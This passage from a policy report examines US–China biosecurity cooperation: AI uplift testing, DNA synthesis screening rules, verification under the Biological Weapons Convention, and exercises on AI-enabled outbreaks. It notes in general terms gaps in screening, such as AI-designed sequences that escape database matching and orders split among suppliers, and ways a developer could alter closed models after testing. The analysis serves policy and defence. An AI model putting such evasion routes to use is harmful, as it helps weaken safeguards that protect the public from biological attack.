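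| Incident notices | Moderate, and greater before an attack than after it | What companies can see of their users |
| Parallel testing | Moderate | Which models are best at dangerous tasks |
| Shared vocabulary | Low by itself, though the other work needs it | Almost nothing |
| Joint biological questions or laboratory trials | Possibly high | The dangerous knowledge itself |

A shared vocabulary is still the natural place to start. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published a glossary in August 2024 with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security, and updated it in January 2026. It lets each side see what the other means without requiring either to change its rules. But according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay from China Focus, there is no mechanism for bringing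 the definitions into the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The essay proposes liaisons between the unofficial dialogues and the two countries' standards bodies, NIST and China's TC260. A biological supplement to the glossary could begin by defining "uplift", since Chinese and American tests have not always measured the same thing.

Scientists can also discuss how to run a good test without revealing its questions. They could compare how many participants a trial needs, how to score a partly correct answer and what to do when a model refuses. These details matter: in the 2025 laboratory trial, too few people finished to give a clear result. Both countries also have trouble keeping research up to date with new models. At the 2025 meeting, one participant noted that research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. An agreed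 method would let each country repeat a test whenever a new model appeared.

Participants at that meeting favoured publishing general findings and sharing sensitive details only with selected people through protected channels. The United States and China could exchange the general findings now and hold back the details until they had more reason to trust each other. Secure systems that keep test data private during an evaluation may eventually help too, and Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with them.

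In parallel testing, each country would test the same model with its own secret questions, and the two would compare broad conclusions. They could share the software that runs the tests, as national AI safety institutes did in a pilot exercise with programs from Britain and Singapore. A disagreement about a model would show that at least one country's methods had missed something. However, an attacker could use a published ranking to choose which model to download. Chinese testers also can't examine a closed American model as thoroughly as Americans can examine GLM-5.2, so Beijing might see the exercise as an inspection of Chinese products unless American companies offered more access.

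The two countries would need to agree on a definition of incident notices before exchanging them. Bucknall and colleagues want any standard to specify which types of incident a company must report, how serious they must be, and who receives which information. A biological notice could give the model, the date and the general kind of request, but leave out the scientific content. That would usually be enough for the other government to ask its own companies whether they had seen the same user.

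Joint laboratory research should rank last among the work the two countries could share, and the American funding ban of July 2026 prevents much of it anyway. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) notes that institutions with federal funding must also monitor some research the government does not fund, so a private grant may not exempt a university's project from monitoring.

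### Outbreak warnings without the WHO

Participants at the 2025 meeting called measures such as outbreak surveillance "no-regret" because these measures help in many kinds of emergency. The information that surveillance produces is also less hazardous than most. A new virus's genome could in principle help someone recreate it, but once the virus is spreading, vaccine makers need the genome immediately and keeping it secret protects very little.

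Surveillance can also raise false alarms. The American BioWatch programme, which samples the air in cities for signs of an attack, has repeatedly reacted to microbes that occur there naturally, and officials lost trust in it. A false alarm could be much worse between rivals, particularly if one suspected the other of an attack. If the two countries told each other which microbes are normally present and how they confirm a detection, that mistake would be less likely.

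The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) makes such exchanges harder. WHO members must report outbreaks that could spread internationally, and the organisation passes warnings on. When both countries were members, they could therefore learn of each other's outbreaks without dealing with each other directly. China must still report outbreaks to the WHO, but by leaving, the United States has lost much of its standing to complain when a report comes late. China, in turn, can be less sure of hearing promptly about an outbreak in the United States.

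Some information is still available, because the WHO publishes many of its warnings and scientists post genetic sequences in open databases. The greater loss may be in the first days of an outbreak, when officials have a few strange cases and are not ready to publish anything. The two countries' disease control agencies could arrange to share information directly during that period. But the arrangement would have to keep working through political quarrels, and each country would lose the political cover of reporting to an international body instead of to its rival.

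### How synthesis screening works

A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA can send the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Companies that screen orders use software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decide whether to fill the order.

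The customer check is harder because a match does not prove bad intent. Vaccine researchers also order parts of dangerous viruses. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), also covers transfers after the first sale. It recommends verifying each recipient of material that contains a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and recording every transfer.

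Many companies already screen orders voluntarily. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A competitor that skips the checks may win those orders, so Gammack wants the government to regulate his own industry. The public benefits could far exceed the costs. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience that every £1 spent on screening in the UK avoids £3.50 in losses, though any such figure depends heavily on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

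AI makes the sequence check less reliable because it can help design dangerous sequences that resemble nothing in the database of known threats. American and Chinese researchers could work on better detection, but testing the software requires someone to create disguised threats, which is again an information hazard. The two countries could exchange detection methods and overall success rates while each kept its test sequences secret.

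Shared software carries its own danger because a dishonest partner could hide a flaw in it that lets certain orders through. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying outsiders to find faults. This approach would suit the basic matching program, but publishing every detail of how a screener recognises new threats would also help people trying to evade it.

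### The American rules

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how American screening developed in reaction to a series of events. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that a virus could be built from its published sequence. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily.

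In April 2024 the White House required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the work stalled. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 3 June by life scientists, technologists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening.

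A replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in a laboratory) from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep its records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

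The new policy is much stricter than the old framework. NIST will test suppliers and their software by trying to fool them, so the government no longer has to rely on companies' own claims. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their federal funding, as they can under the rest of Trump's 2025 order on biological research.

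Most of the remaining weaknesses come from tying the rules to federal money. A private laboratory, company or individual can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work also depends on funding that Congress may not provide, and a future administration could change the policy.

A law would solve much of this. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 and Democrat Amy Klobuchar supports. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and require a review of federal biosecurity powers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene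 Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the bill covers every supplier that sells to American customers and provides for audits and adversarial tests. A narrower House bill keeps mandatory screening but drops the NIST testing scheme and the wider review. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them early in the term that begins in January 2027.

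American law could also change what Chinese suppliers do without negotiation. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. But American policy is pushing some Chinese suppliers out of that market. In 2017, BGI Bio-Solutions, part of the Chinese genetics group BGI, joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen. BGI is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, however, so it may lose federal customers under the BIOSECURE Act. A company that expects to lose its American customers even if it screens has less reason to follow American screening rules.

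### China's law and two uncertain figures

China has no national rule that requires suppliers to screen orders. The closest provision is Article 63 of its Biosecurity Law, which requires government departments and military bodies to strengthen monitoring and investigation of activities such as importing, obtaining, creating and transferring organisms, toxins, equipment or technologies usable for bioterrorism or biological weapons. They must also take "all necessary preventative" measures.

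According to ChinaTalk, parts of the Biosecurity Law could plausibly be read as calling for DNA orders to be screened. That seems right about a regulator's authority, since it could cite Article 63 to make suppliers check their orders. But Article 63 places its duties on the state and does not mention DNA suppliers, sequence lengths or customer checks, so a Chinese company that ships without screening does not obviously break it. Beijing would need to issue a more specific regulation before it could show Washington that screening was compulsory.

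China has some practical advantages. GenScript, a large Chinese supplier, also belongs to the consortium, and Chinese experts have worked with IBBIS, a Swiss-based nonprofit that offers suppliers a standalone screening tool called the Common Mechanism. ChinaTalk also suggests that China would find customer checks easier because the state already verifies most people's identities. That would help only partly, because a supplier needs to know whether a customer has a legitimate use for the order as well as who placed it, and many of its customers may be abroad.

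People often cite two figures to support including China. ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and that firms with about 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily. It gives no source for either number, so neither is a firm basis for policy. Because the first is a share of companies and the second is a share of production capacity, they also cannot be combined to estimate how much unscreened DNA comes from China.

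The share of orders screened can differ greatly from the share of suppliers that screen. In a country with 50 suppliers, for example, five large ones might handle 90% of orders and screen them all, while the other 45 screen nothing. Screening would then cover 90% of orders but only 10% of suppliers. The share of orders describes a typical customer's experience, but the share of suppliers is more relevant to terrorism because a terrorist needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

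*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio that more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers by 2030. This target is for the number of companies, whereas ChinaTalk's 80% is an unsourced estimate of present capacity, so the target could still be a long way off even if the estimate is right.

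### What each country could report

ChinaTalk wants the two governments to begin with a minimal common standard. They would agree on which orders to check, the minimum sequence length to screen, the broad categories of pathogen and toxin that require review, and what suppliers must know about their customers. This would reveal little sensitive information, since specialists already know the basic categories. A complete and current list of dangerous sequences would be more sensitive, particularly if it included unpublished findings about what makes a pathogen more dangerous. Each country could keep its own detailed list and share only the categories.

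Each could then publish a short annual report as a form of demonstrated cooperation. The most useful contents would be:

- the share of suppliers that have passed an independent check, and the share of orders that those suppliers handle
- the number of orders screened, and the number sent to a person for review
- the results of tests in which officials place realistic but harmless orders to see whether suppliers catch them
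- the rules for benchtop machines, and how many machines meet them.

The first item needs both shares, as the example of the imaginary country illustrates. Companies dislike disclosing how many orders they receive, but a national total would hide individual firms' figures. The number of orders sent for review is hard to interpret alone, because a low number might mean that a country has few suspicious customers or that its software misses them.

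Test results are more informative, provided there are enough tests. If officials placed 50 independent test orders and suppliers caught them all, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect score on five tests would show very little. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, and the two governments could adopt a similar goal.

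The reports should not name the suppliers that fail. Monrad and colleagues want public disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which company might let an order through. Regulators could deal with the failing suppliers privately and publish the national result. The United States should have better figures once its new policy is fully in force, because verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

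Information about particular suspicious customers is more valuable but much more awkward to share. A government may not want to admit that a would-be terrorist lives in its territory, and ChinaTalk thinks Beijing would be especially reluctant. ChinaTalk therefore expects each country to handle its own flagged customers at first. It also suggests keeping the subject out of the WHO and the BWC, where old disputes about sovereignty and inspection might get in the way. Neutral groups such as IBBIS could hold the technical discussions instead.

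### What screening would still miss

Even excellent national systems would leave gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the American policy but warned that somebody could divide an order among several suppliers so that each saw only part of it, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on an article in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not require it. She also noted that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA, so she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

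Parallel national laws could most directly close the gap left by suppliers that don't screen. If the United States and China both required every supplier to screen, not just those serving government-funded scientists, rejected customers would have to look in other countries. Some would find a supplier there, so the common standard should be easy for other countries to adopt. Rules for benchtop machines could also spread, since a manufacturer that sells in both countries would probably rather build one secure machine than two versions.

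Divided orders are a harder problem because neither country can solve it with its own records alone. Suppliers would have to compare the orders they had received, which contain customers' trade secrets. A neutral organisation might in principle look for suspicious combinations without showing either government the other country's customers. But companies would have to trust it with extremely valuable data, and each government would have to believe that the other had not gained access.

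## Could either side check that the other keeps its word?

Verification means gathering enough evidence to judge whether a state is keeping a promise, early enough to respond if it isn't. No method catches every violation, and delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention talks in August 2025 generally accepted this, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports from Geneva for CBW Events. They did not settle how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. That depends on the promise, because a lapse in DNA screening might let one bad order through, while a hidden weapons programme could run for decades.

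### Why biology is harder to inspect

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure. These materials generally come from large, expensive plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares a country's records of them with its own measurements. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as possibly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy they must be able to detect.

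Biology has no comparable number, because microbes multiply. A laboratory could destroy nearly all of a dangerous culture in front of inspectors and regrow it from a sample they never saw. The equipment is ordinary, and the site can be small. Around 2000, a Pentagon agency built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to learn whether a hostile state or group could build one unnoticed. The plant worked, though it made only harmless bacteria.

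Whether the BWC bans something depends on its purpose, a principle called the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that this keeps the treaty relevant to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. But it also means inspectors must work out why a laboratory has something, and usually the best they can do is compare what a site contains with what its owners say it does. For example, the owners of a vaccine plant with ten times the capacity its sales require would need to explain the excess.

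Trade secrets limit even that comparison. A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe or a way of growing it, and an inspector could carry the microbe home in a sample. American and Chinese drug companies compete, so each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying for business as well as for the military.

AI and automation make checking a little harder. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants at the Livermore workshop observed that oversight still relies on physical sites, national borders and lists of known pathogens, but laboratories now sell services remotely and researchers share data across countries. A dangerous design can be stored as a computer file in one country and sent as an order to a laboratory in another.

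### The Soviet programme and the trilateral visits

The Soviet Union helped to write the BWC and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, which it created in the early 1970s, looked like a civilian organisation and did make some vaccines and medicines. The programme, which included Biopreparat and the military laboratories behind it, eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The BWC gave Washington no right to inspect. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as the United States, China and Russia do now. The meat story persuaded some Western scientists, and the argument lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged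 that the military was responsible. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, interviewed families, mapped the victims' movements and found that most of them had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw test chambers and production capacity that poorly matched the civilian explanations, and their hosts evaded direct questions. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. One member, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, concluded that the United States had no active weapons programme. By his account, Soviet officials wanted the team's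 report to claim that it did. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and described the Soviet programme in more detail than Pasechnik had.

Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on visits to settle the remaining doubts, under what became known as the trilateral process. Each country would open its non-military biological sites to the others at any time. Visitors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as commercial secrets were protected. Visits to military sites would follow once the three governments had negotiated rules for them.

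American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited Western sites, including drug companies' plants. The process broke down over the military laboratories. Russia insisted on equal access to Western military sites, the three governments never agreed on the rules, and the talks lapsed in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors have never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories. The State Department now cites renovations at one of them, the institute at Sergiyev Posad, as grounds for suspicion.

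The visits gave experts physical evidence to compare with the defectors' accounts and made the Soviet cover story harder to maintain. But the experts knew where to go and what to ask largely because of Pasechnik, and their access stopped at the places they suspected most. The Soviet team's experience also suggests that open laboratories might not reassure Beijing or Washington, since a government that has decided its rival is cheating can describe almost any biological site as proof.

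### The inspection protocol of 2001

Meanwhile, BWC members were trying to give the treaty its own inspection system. Government experts reviewed 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. Members would declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new international body would visit some declared sites at random, ask about unclear declarations, and investigate suspected violations if enough members agreed.

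The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001 and said that changes to the text could not fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, who could hide their work at an undeclared site or inside a legitimate one. A visit that found nothing might even give false reassurance. Declarations and visits could also reveal details of American biodefence, including which threats the country was unprepared for, and put companies' trade secrets at risk. The United States also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls.

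Supporters of the protocol, who included most of America's European allies, replied that it was never meant to provide certainty. They argued that declarations would force a cheating government to tell a consistent story for years, and that inspectors could prove a site was undeclared more easily than they could prove intent. They also argued that inspections need not expose trade secrets, since the draft let a host cover equipment and refuse samples, and chemical companies had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 without losing their secrets. Critics of the American position added that American negotiators had pushed to weaken the visits before complaining that they were too weak. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including the Nevada plant. Some critics concluded that Washington had wanted to avoid declaring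 them, though American officials maintained that the projects were defensive and legal.

Both sides were partly right. Suppose a country declares 200 sites and inspectors visit 25 of them at random each year. Each site then has a 12.5% chance of a visit in any year and about a 49% chance over five years, which would make it risky to use a declared site for illegal work. An undeclared site has no chance of a random visit. The United States was therefore right that a determined government could avoid the visits, but it had no better alternative, and without the protocol the same government could use its declared sites as well.

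The negotiators decided by consensus, so one country's objection was enough to end the work. CBW Events reports that several delegations had wanted to carry on without the United States. In December 2001 the United States also tried to cancel the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's five-yearly review conference adjourned for a year.

### The Geneva talks since 2022

BWC members took up verification again in 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group must report to the next review conference in 2027. Its last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

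By August 2026, members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But all the agreements are provisional, so any member can withdraw them if the whole report fails, and the remaining passages include the hardest ones. Members still disagree about how much power to give the annual meetings between review conferences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights the dispute over technology transfers. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and expertise, while others insist on their right to refuse an export. American restrictions on Chinese biotechnology are part of this dispute, so competition between the two countries directly affects the treaty talks.

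Even complete success in December would not produce inspections. Members agree that the 2027 conference should set up another working group on compliance and verification, open to all of them. It might meet for 20 days a year and cost roughly $600,000. That is about 30% of the BWC's present annual budget, which implies a total of only around $2 million. Some delegates in Geneva estimated that a new BWC organisation would take a decade or more to create, even if negotiations on a legal agreement began now.

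The positions of the three powers are easy to misread:

- **The United States** wants verification to concentrate on the treaty's first two articles, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy them or turn them to peaceful use. Many countries want a wider scope, including the promise of peaceful cooperation. In August the American delegation also questioned the words "legally-binding".
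- **China** called in November 2025 for a "legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". This goes well beyond the American position, but it costs Beijing little while agreement is so unlikely. A better test would be whether China would let inspectors into the military medical institutes whose toxin research worries Washington.
- **Russia** spoke more often than anyone else at the December 2025 session. CBW Events could not tell whether its delegation wanted a better text or was using up the time. Russia has also proposed that members declare their military laboratories abroad, which fits its accusations against the United States.

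A smaller dispute, over the Tianjin guidelines, shows how far relations have worsened. The guidelines are voluntary principles for scientists' conduct that Chinese and American universities helped develop. The United States supported endorsing them in 2022 but refused in December 2025. In August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them, while China said "acknowledge" was the weakest verb it could accept.

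Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was still optimistic but warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates were already asking privately whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

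### Could AI do the checking?

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would enforce the ban on biological weapons by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the US government had opposed formal verification for most of the years since 2001. Many participants at Livermore welcomed it, but others were doubtful because nobody knew where the idea had come from, there was no public plan, and countries suspected of breaking the ban could veto it in Geneva.

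Little seems to have followed the speech. The workshop met six months later, and CBW Events' daily accounts of the August 2026 session mention no American proposal for such a system. The planned group on verification would be an obvious place to discuss one.

CBW Events raised two difficulties soon after the speech. The first is what data to train the system on. If governments shared a system trained on secret intelligence, it might leak that intelligence, but without it the system would have to rely mainly on public information, and some delegations already object to using open sources. The second is that most AI systems cannot show how they reached a result. A government accused of making weapons would demand the reasons, and so would any country the accuser wanted to persuade.

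AI could still help by comparing a country's declarations with its scientists' papers, its equipment purchases and satellite pictures of its laboratories, and pointing out contradictions that no human team would have time to find. After an outbreak, it could look for signs of engineering in a genome, as participants at Livermore suggested. It could not show what was happening inside a building or why someone was growing a microbe. It would also have few examples to train on, since Cross and Carus count only about two dozen state programmes since 1900, most of them from long before modern biotechnology.

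False alarms would be a serious problem because real violations are so rare. Suppose a system examines 10,000 laboratories, five of which are doing illegal work. It catches 90% of the guilty ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the innocent. It would then flag about 100 innocent laboratories and four or five guilty ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. Analysts could use such a list to decide where to look first, but a government that accused every flagged laboratory would be wrong almost every time, which could be dangerous between suspicious rivals.

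### What outsiders can check about AI models

Some promises about AI models are much easier for a rival to check than others, and the easiest are those about open-weight models. If a Chinese developer publishes a safety evaluation of such a model, American testers can download it, use the file's digital fingerprint to confirm that it is the version the developer tested, and repeat the evaluation instead of trusting the developer's results.

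With a closed model, outsiders can test only what the company lets them use. A third-party test can show how one version responded on certain days, and keeping the questions secret makes it hard to prepare the model for the test. But the company could later change the model or its filters, give a government customer a version without filters, or keep a more capable model for its own staff. Repeated, unannounced tests of the public service would catch some changes but would not cover private versions.

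Incident reports have a different weakness, since a year without any could mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that officials kept quiet. A report that a user sought help with a dangerous virus is believable, because admitting it is embarrassing. Each country could check a few of the other's reports against its own, but only for incidents both had noticed, such as when a suspicious user had tried both American and Chinese models.

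No outsider could confirm that a state laboratory is not using AI to design a weapon. The laboratory could run an open model or its own design tool on its own computers, with unpublished data, and nobody outside would see the requests. A pledge not to use AI for biological weapons would therefore be at least as hard to verify as the BWC. A pledge to test every model for biological misuse before release sounds less ambitious but is much easier to check.

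### Which promises could each method support?

Checking does not have to be very reliable if cheating brings only a small gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state that secretly drops its safeguards gains 0.5 units a year until its rival finds out, then loses 0.5 a year once both have dropped them. If the state values next year's gains and losses at 90% of this year's, cheating is not worthwhile when the yearly chance of discovery is above about 11%.

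To deter cheating, the chance of discovery must exceed (*G* / *L*) × (1 − *d*) / *d*, where *G* is the yearly gain from cheating, *L* is the yearly loss after discovery, and *d* is the weight given to next year relative to this one. If a secret weapon were worth 5 units a year instead of 0.5, the required chance would be 111%, so even certain discovery would not deter cheating without a heavier penalty. Modest checks could therefore support a promise about DNA screening or model testing, but a promise about weapons would need good detection and serious consequences.

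| Method | Promises it could support | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with inspections | Accurate declarations of laboratories and factories, and access after a suspicious outbreak | Undeclared sites, closed military laboratories and cases that a powerful member can block |
| Reciprocal transparency | DNA screening, tests of released AI models, notices of accidents and incidents | Secret weapons work, which a state would leave out of its reports |
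| National intelligence alone | None that both sides can confirm, though each can prepare for cheating | Small hidden programmes, and persuading other countries |

The best evidence that inspections can work comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that the country had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and neither the United States nor China would accept anything similar. A treaty they might accept would give inspectors less access, though routine visits could still encourage governments to keep their declarations accurate.

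Reciprocal transparency means each country shows the other selected facts, without a common inspectorate. The BWC already has a weak version of this. Its members are supposed to exchange annual declarations, called confidence-building measures. A record 117 had done so by early December 2025, but that is still fewer than two-thirds of them, and nobody checks the contents. Outside auditors could improve on this for DNA suppliers and AI developers. Participants at Livermore discussed "bioaudits" modelled on financial audits, with certificates that a company could show to customers. An auditor from the company's own country would protect its secrets, but the rival government would have to believe that the auditor was independent. Americans would find that harder to believe of a Chinese auditor, and vice versa.

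Governments will use intelligence whatever agreements they sign. It can cover sites that inspectors may not visit, and a defector such as Pasechnik can reveal more than years of diplomacy. But intelligence is unreliable on its own. American agencies missed most of the Soviet programme, and before the 2003 invasion they wrongly concluded that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. They had relied heavily on one source who had invented his story. Intelligence is also hard to share. An American official who knew that China was cheating might be unable to prove it without exposing the source, and Beijing could dismiss the charge as it has dismissed others.

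The methods work better together. Intelligence can help inspectors decide where to go, declarations give analysts specific claims to check, and audits of ordinary commercial activity reduce the number of harmless anomalies that need explaining. For the United States and China, reciprocal transparency is the realistic place to start, because it suits the promises they are most likely to make. Neither government should take it as a reason to relax its defences against weapons the other might have.

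### Inside or outside the BWC?

The record in Geneva supports ChinaTalk's advice to keep bilateral work on DNA screening out of the BWC, where disputes over inspection could stall it. Members have spent years on a report that would mainly lead to more talks. Nearly 190 members would have to agree to any new rule, so Russia or Iran could block one that Washington and Beijing both wanted. China is also reluctant to report biosecurity failures to international bodies.

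The opposing argument is that if the two leading biotechnology powers settled biological questions privately, smaller countries would have less reason to spend money and political effort on the BWC just when its talks may collapse. They would also have no say in rules that affected them. The trilateral process of the 1990s illustrates the risk. It took place outside the BWC, and the three governments kept much of what they learned to themselves. When it failed, the other BWC members had neither the findings nor a procedure for continuing the work.

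This objection is much weaker for screening and AI tests than for weapons. The BWC has no system for overseeing either, so a bilateral arrangement would not replace anything. An agreement between the United States and China to handle suspected weapons work privately would be different, because every BWC member has an interest in whether another is breaking the ban. Participants at Livermore thought governments should supplement the BWC, not replace it, even though the treaty had been unable to resolve suspicions about its most powerful members.

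The two countries could also reduce the damage, without giving up much, by giving the BWC's other members the same yearly screening figures they gave each other. Those members could then copy the measures or question the figures, but could not veto the measures. The United States could show goodwill in December by accepting the word "acknowledge" for guidelines it was willing to endorse four years ago.

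## What do players choose in exercises about AI-enabled outbreaks?

No government has yet had to respond to a pandemic that someone made with AI, so researchers have to use made-up crises to study how officials would handle one. In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers in such a crisis and talk through what they would do. Organisers usually call it a wargame if somebody also plays a rival. The results are better evidence about American thinking than about Chinese thinking, because Americans designed the main exercises and were most of the players.

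### RAND's accidental pandemic

In RAND's biological exercises, an AI-generated virus accidentally escapes and causes a global pandemic, while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists.

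The runs belong to a larger series about artificial general intelligence. According to RAND's account of a sister scenario, players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president. One player leads the discussion as National Security Advisor. The group works out what the crisis means for the country's security, considers options from their staffs and recommends a course to the president. Each session lasts two hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. With about 12 people in each Viral Uplift session, each had roughly ten minutes to speak, which is enough time for a first reaction but hardly enough to work out a policy towards Beijing.

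Shenk and colleagues found that players' recommendations consistently depended on their answers to a few disputed questions. One was whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats or a game changer. A force multiplier would make existing weapons programmes and skilled groups more effective, so intelligence agencies could keep watching the same suspects, but more closely. A game changer would enable people who could not have attempted an attack before, so the agencies' existing list of suspects would be incomplete. Uplift research has not settled the question, because the 2025 laboratory trial did not rule out a modest effect on novices, and the models have improved since.

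Players also had to judge whether to restrict AI models or pursue particular threat actors, a choice that matters a great deal for relations with China. Chinese open-weight models offer a way around American restrictions, so restricting models requires either Beijing's cooperation or a way to pressure it. Pursuing actors looks easier to do alone, and the two governments might even share intelligence about a terrorist group. But the scenario also includes states that want biological weapons, and if China were one of them, pursuing actors would lead to confrontation.

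Players also disagreed about thresholds for escalation and deterrence, or how far another state could go before the United States should threaten or punish it. These thresholds are hard to set because the first outbreak is an accident rather than an attack. Players must instead decide whether a rival laboratory's work on a similar virus justifies action. Because such research is dual-use, a low threshold could mean punishing a country for developing a vaccine.

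The players' recommendations also depended on how they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. This tradeoff would be unusually difficult during a pandemic, because the models officials wanted to restrict might also be speeding up the search for a treatment.

### Why surveillance came first

The participants considered better biological surveillance and early warning the most important capability to build. They also wanted to monitor the spread of dangerous capabilities and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. All of these are ways to gather information, which makes sense because the participants had just spent two hours arguing without the facts in dispute.

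Players probably ranked surveillance first partly because the scenario put them in the middle of an outbreak. Surveillance is also worth having whichever side is right about AI, and the government can start building it without first persuading AI companies or China. But a divided group will often favor the measure nobody objects to, which may not be the one that would save the most lives.

Most countries have surveillance built for natural diseases. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks (2026) argues that adversaries can now use computers to design threats that evade this surveillance and defeat stockpiled medicines. The article expresses more confidence about present capabilities than the public evidence supports. Still, if it is even partly right, a government that follows the players' advice should pay for metagenomic sequencing before it adds more tests for known pathogens.

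An American committee also cannot fully meet this priority alone, because early warning of an outbreak in China would depend on what the Chinese government shared.

### Munich's extremist group

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise about terrorism in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes how 14 senior figures worked through it in three stages. They included Graham Allison of Harvard, the director of a German military microbiology institute, and two people from Twist Bioscience, a company that sells synthetic DNA. Two participants, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, came from Chinese organisations.

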